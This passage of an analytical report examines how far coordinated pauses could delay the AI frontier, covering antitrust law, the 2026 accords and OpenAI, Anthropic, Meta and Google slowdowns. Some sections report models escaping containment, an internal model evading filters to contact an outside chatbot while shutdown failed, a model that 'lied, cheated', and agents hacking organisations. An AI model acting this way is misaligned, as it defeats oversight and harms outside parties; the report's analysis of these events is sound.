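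|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 64% | rises from 50% to 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 51% | rises from 33% to 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 33% | rises from 20% to 100% |
| 8 | 28 | 17% | rises from 12.5% to 100% |

In practice, companies don't decide independently. Each company that joins may make it easier for the next, which then has fewer rivals left to fear. A trusted inspector also reduces the work of verification, because eight companies would need only eight inspections, whereas without an inspector each company would have to check the other seven. But inspection doesn't remove the reward for holding out, which is largest when every other company has stopped, and that is also when one more company stopping would benefit the world most.

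By the December count, a two-month pause would need agreement from three companies, while a year-long pause would need agreement from eight to ten, some in the United States and some in China. Longer pauses are therefore harder to arrange as well as more expensive. Anthropic pointed out in June that the parties would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

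### Antitrust limits

American competition law adds an obstacle that a company acting alone doesn't face. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output, and Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like one of these. Safety may be no defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

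Felstead applies the law to a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the scheme carries little legal risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend than a formal agreement between the companies, but they still work like a joint restriction. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause more reliable, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A developer that slows alone therefore faces the least legal risk, but it usually delays the frontier least.

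A company that lost an antitrust case could owe triple damages. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. That fear is realistic. On 21 September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) on a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Their leaders had publicly endorsed a slower pace nine days earlier.

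AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration responded that the companies wanted protection from competition. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more safety regulation and an exemption, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

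Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though several wanted guidance from the agencies, such as letters stating in advance whether an agency would challenge a particular plan. One expert said industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But joint safety work is easier to defend than a joint limit on speed. Felstead thinks a law requiring every developer to stop at a given level of capability would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

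### The attempts of 2026

Four attempts in 2026 to slow AI development or make it safer involved several leading companies. The coverage of each can be judged against the developers that were within six months of the frontier on 3 December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Moonshot, Meta, Amazon and, less certainly, SpaceXAI and Z.ai.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the July petition "Pacing the Frontier". It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios). But the petition did not commit any company to anything, because the signatories were individuals.

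On 12 September, Amodei published a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
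3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The plan doesn't require companies to halt training. Within nine hours, the heads of three rivals had endorsed its direction. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developers were not among the endorsers.

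The White House Accord of 29 September had more signatories but committed them to less. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire independent auditors and set up board committees to review the auditors' findings. These steps are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding" and its text leaves room for later laws.

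The Accord sets no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", and reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump backed the rapid construction of data centres at the same event. The auditors could eventually help verify a speed limit if the companies or the government adopted one.

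| Attempt | Near-frontier developers involved | Near-frontier developers outside | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Amazon, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai (no signatories named) | Asks for the tools to set one |
| Endorsements | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI | Meta, Amazon, Moonshot, Z.ai | Supported in principle |
| Second step of Amodei's plan | Would cover all six American developers | Moonshot, Z.ai | Proposed |
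| White House Accord | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | Amazon, Moonshot, Z.ai | None |

Suppose the companies in each group had stopped in early December. In the steady model, the four endorsers could have delayed the released frontier by two or three months, until Meta or Moonshot caught up. The Accord's five developers could have delayed it by 3.1 months, which was Moonshot's lag, and adding Amazon would not have raised that limit. In the random model with eight equal developers, adding Amazon makes a large difference, because the expected wait is 2.7 times as long if five stop and four times as long if six do.

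Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. He wrote that if American companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. But the limit is longer than Moonshot's measured lag if Moonshot relies on American models. If the American companies stopped a year short of a capability, and Moonshot advanced at half its usual speed after catching up, it would reach that capability about 15 months later than they would have without stopping. At 80% of its usual speed, it would reach it about six months later than they would have.

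### Would a joint slowdown entrench the largest companies?

Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics say a slowdown among the largest AI companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks. Amodei's essay gives the critics some support, because he argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

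Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on which companies it applies to. If only the leaders slow down, their rivals catch up. If every company must halve its speed, one that is six months behind needs a year to reach the leader's present level, and the leader keeps its advantage for twice as long. A fixed ceiling on capability would let smaller companies catch up until they reached it.

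An agreement to slow down could let one rival overtake the leaders and stop another from catching up. If it were enforced only in America, for example, it could hold back a small American company while China's Moonshot went ahead. But a critic can't consistently argue that it would do both to the same rival.

One reply to the critics is to exempt companies that are far from the frontier. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should place fewer burdens on smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. An exemption answers the objection for a start-up two years behind, but not for a company such as Amazon. Amazon is close enough to the leaders that exempting it could shorten the delay, but holding it to their pace would take away its chance to catch up. A legal ceiling would answer more of the objection than a private agreement, because the leading companies would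 not set the terms themselves, though they could still lobby for favorable ones.

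## Checking the estimate against slowdowns that happened

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a model, and Anthropic put off its next large training run. To compare these slowdowns with the delay formulas, one needs six facts about each:

- what the developer slowed
- how long the slowdown lasted
- where the developer stood beforehand
- who led afterwards
- whether the frontier departed from its earlier trend
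- whether rivals changed their plans

The fifth is the hardest to establish because the predicted delays are small. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 1.25 points a month, so a two-week delay lowers it by about 0.6 points and a three-day delay by about 0.1. The two best models of June 2026 were 0.29 points apart, too close for anyone to be sure which was stronger. Scores also rise in jumps. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April and still had the highest score 54 days later, so the best score stayed flat for longer than either of OpenAI's pauses.

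A short slowdown won't appear as a dip in the trend, but the historical record can at least show which developer advanced the frontier next and how soon.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's July 2026 breach reached the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several slowdowns that followed. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then fairly quickly allowed this again with restrictions. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, on the latest models meant for customers. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted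 it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

A separate discovery added to the delay. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that its next model, Astra, was able to break into well-protected systems without human help. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

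Some of the work was therefore delayed for more than "two weeks", and the rest for less. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but on 18 August a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give the delay in weeks.

The new monitoring might eventually delay research more than the pause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. If that applied to all research computing and the budget stayed the same, 83% of the computing power would be left for research. With the diminishing returns that Gan assumes, research would then go about 91% as fast and lose about a month of progress a year. The real loss is probably smaller because the monitoring doesn't cover everything, but unlike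 the pause, the monitoring continues.

Before the pause, OpenAI was either first or a close second. It led Anthropic by 1.8 months on Epoch AI's index in mid-June, but in July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) said the company was trying to regain the initiative.

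Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, at first only to businesses, and said that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. OpenAI didn't say how long the slowdown delayed Astra's release. If the delay was two weeks, Astra would otherwise have come out on 20 August, and the slowdown set the released frontier back 12 days for abilities that Fable 5.1 also had and 14 days for those that only Astra had. That would fit the steady model's prediction for a leader.

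Progress on unreleased models is even harder to follow. Five days after the release, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Outsiders can't tell whether the pause that delayed Astra also held back the stronger model.

### A second pause and a cancelled model

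On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. This was its second halt in three months, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching federal websites. But the company's incident report attributes the pause to a different incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On 20 September, an internal model had found a gap in the filters that kept it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for more than two hours.

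This pause covered training, evaluations and the use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models, with no internet access during frontier training. The pause therefore lasted up to four weeks. OpenAI also decided to stop training the model that had escaped and planned a new run instead. It could have lost more than four weeks of progress on that model, depending on how far the abandoned run had got.

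Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, after releasing GPT-6 Astra early in September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the cancelled model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

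Cancelling a finished model delays the released frontier but not necessarily the internal one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on 17 November. Suppose OpenAI had planned to launch the cancelled model on 1 October. If that model was no stronger than Gemini 4 Carbon, cancelling it delayed the released frontier by at most 27 days. If it was stronger than Gemini but no stronger than GPT-6.2 Astra, the delay was at most 47 days. The delay would be shorter if the planned launch was later, and zero if the cancelled model would not have led.

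A rival was ahead when OpenAI's pause ended, but the pause may not have been the reason, because the lead was changing often anyway. In the random model, with five equal developers and a new best AI model every three months on average, a rival has a 22% chance of releasing the next one during any four-week pause.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, or how well it behaves as its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart"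 and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

The announcement included two other measures. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei described this experiment as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors.

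The waiting period sets research back by much less than 14 days, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the two-week wait sets it back 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed, the wait sets it back a week. This delay grows as AI does more of the research, which is also when a speed limit would matter most.

Moving the staff may slow Anthropic for longer than either of the other measures. A postponed run can start in January, but moving more than 100 people to safety work reduces the effort on capabilities for as long as they stay there. The size of the reduction depends on how many of them stay.

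If Anthropic loses the full six weeks, the steady model gives a frontier delay of at most a month, because that was Anthropic's lead in early December and OpenAI or Google DeepMind would then go ahead. If only half of Anthropic's progress depends on starting the run on time, it loses three weeks and may keep its lead. For a six-week loss, the random model gives a frontier delay of about eight days with five equal developers, or two weeks with three.

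People disagree about how much research the delay slows. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and computing power on the later stages of their training, as part of a normal cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third thought that Anthropic wouldn't throw away trust for so small a gain unless superintelligence was only months away. These replies make an outright fake less likely, but a sincere delay to one stage could still leave most other research running. Amodei doesn't call the measure a pause, and in the same essay he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

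METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, a six-week delay opens as large a gap in capability as a 12-week delay would have in late 2025. The delay is also harder to detect, because a company that loses six weeks in a year of doubled speed still progresses much faster than its old trend.

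It is too early to check any of these predictions. The new run has not begun, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic's current models remain available, so the delay can't affect the best released models until the company would otherwise have launched a model from the new run.

Investors' reaction to Anthropic's delay is early evidence on whether slowing down harms the company that does it. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

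### Developers that fell behind without choosing to

Announced safety pauses have been short, and developers have spent longer away from the frontier when they fell behind for technical or commercial reasons.

In February 2026, Meta's best released model was 19.5 months behind, at a level Epoch AI's trend line had passed around July 2024. Meta must therefore have been at least about six months behind at the start of 2025 and at least about 18 months behind by the end. Throughout 2025, a company with about 16% of the computing power of the five largest American developers did not advance the frontier of released models.

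The steady model predicts no delay from Meta's slowdown, because Meta was not in the lead. The random model predicts that if Meta would normally have provided 16% of the field's chance of success, losing it for 12 months delays the frontier by about two months, or 2.5 points on the index. No such shortfall is visible, since the frontier kept its pace of about 15 points a year and the best model in June 2026 was almost four points above the trend.

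This favours the steady model only slightly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on computing was growing three- or fourfold a year, which could easily hide the loss of two months. Meta also kept working, so its staff may have produced ideas that others used. Since early 2024 Meta had always been at least five months behind the trend, which suggests that its chance of leading was well below its share of the chips.

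Meta then made up most of its lost ground with one release in April 2026. A leader that pauses has less to copy when it restarts, unless its rivals have passed it.

Google was behind for a shorter time, and its return was more surprising. In August 2026, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google had fallen behind again, and suggested this was partly due to internal politics, a lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI. Other developers advanced the frontier with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. But between early September and late October, Google went from seventh place to first.

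The steady model does not easily explain how Google reached the front by October. Google was 4.3 months behind in June, and under that model it could catch up by then only if every developer ahead of it lost at least that much time. OpenAI's two pauses added up to about six weeks. The random model can explain Google's rise without such long delays. Another possible explanation is that Google's internal models were much closer to the frontier than its released ones. In that case, the steady model may be right about development, but released models were a poor guide to which developers were near the frontier.

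GPT-4 led for a year after March 2023. OpenAI didn't clearly beat it in that time and no rival was close enough to take over sooner, so the best released models hardly improved. OpenAI hadn't announced a slowdown, and it may have been working at full speed on later models. In autumn 2026, by contrast, Google released a new leading model within a month of OpenAI cancelling one. This difference is the clearest sign in the record that the number of close rivals matters, though two episodes can't separate that effect from the general increase in the speed of AI development.

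### The predictions beside the record

In the table below, the random model assumes five equal developers and an expected wait of 12 months. For Meta, it uses the company's share of computing power instead of an equal share.

| Slowdown | Steady model's delay | Random model's delay | Who moved the released frontier next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer 2026 | 14 days if OpenAI led, none if Anthropic did | 3 days | Anthropic on 1 September, OpenAI on 3 September |
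| OpenAI, up to four weeks from 25 September | up to 28 days, but no more than its lead | 5 days | Google on 28 October |
| Anthropic, at least six weeks from November | up to a month | 8 days | too early to say |
| Meta, all of 2025 | none | 2 months | other American developers, at the usual pace |

None of the results rules out either model. For the three recent cases, the two models' predictions differ by less than the usual gap between releases, so the same launch dates could fit both. Meta's case fits the steady model somewhat better, while Google's return favors the random one. The cases do count against two stronger claims. Google's launch came soon after a rival's pause, which is evidence against the claim that one company's pause can stop the frontier from advancing when several rivals are close. OpenAI released what it called a better model than Anthropic's soon after the first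 pause and took second place after the second, which is evidence against the claim that a company can no longer compete after pausing for a few weeks.

### Whether rivals followed

No public report shows a rival pausing its own training in response to OpenAI's summer pause. Siegler compared the mood that August to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were content to let others lead, though their companies still had teams that seemed to be trying to build frontier models. Siegler also listed less flattering explanations for the lull, including wanting to cut spending before going public and a shortage of computing power.

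The US government opposed doing the same. In the week after GPT-6 Astra's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. After OpenAI's second pause had begun, Condon reported that Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes" on the grounds that the United States was far ahead of China. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because a country far ahead has more room to slow down than one about to be overtaken.

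Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a greater slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, said neither company was acting responsibly. Amodei called for a slower pace later that week, and rivals endorsed that direction. OpenAI paused for a second time two weeks after his call, but it was responding to its own model's escape.

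Anthropic's delay could be the first case of a leading developer slowing down because another had. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic was able to delay partly because OpenAI had already lost about as much time, and because Chinese companies were falling behind as distillation became harder. Amodei said only that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard. But the two companies also had similar reasons to slow down. Both were quickly developing more capable models, and Anthropic had admitted that its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot. The two delays could therefore have been separate reactions to the same danger.

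OpenAI replied publicly the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, Lotz reported. They supported restraint across the industry but did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's.

Companies that slow down in turn can still delay the frontier as much as if they slowed down together. Suppose two equally advanced companies are far ahead of everyone else. The first pauses for six weeks while the second moves ahead, so the frontier isn't delayed. Then the second pauses for six weeks while the first catches up, and the frontier doesn't advance. At the end they are level again and the frontier is six weeks late, as it would be if both had paused at once. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay roughly follow this pattern, but Google has been close behind or in front since October.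 As long as Google keeps going, the delay can be no longer than Google's lag behind the leader.

Chinese developers showed no sign of waiting. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. OpenAI's pauses explain little of that drop, although a slowdown by the leaders would be expected to shorten the lag. The American model used for comparison was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was released before Anthropic's delay began.
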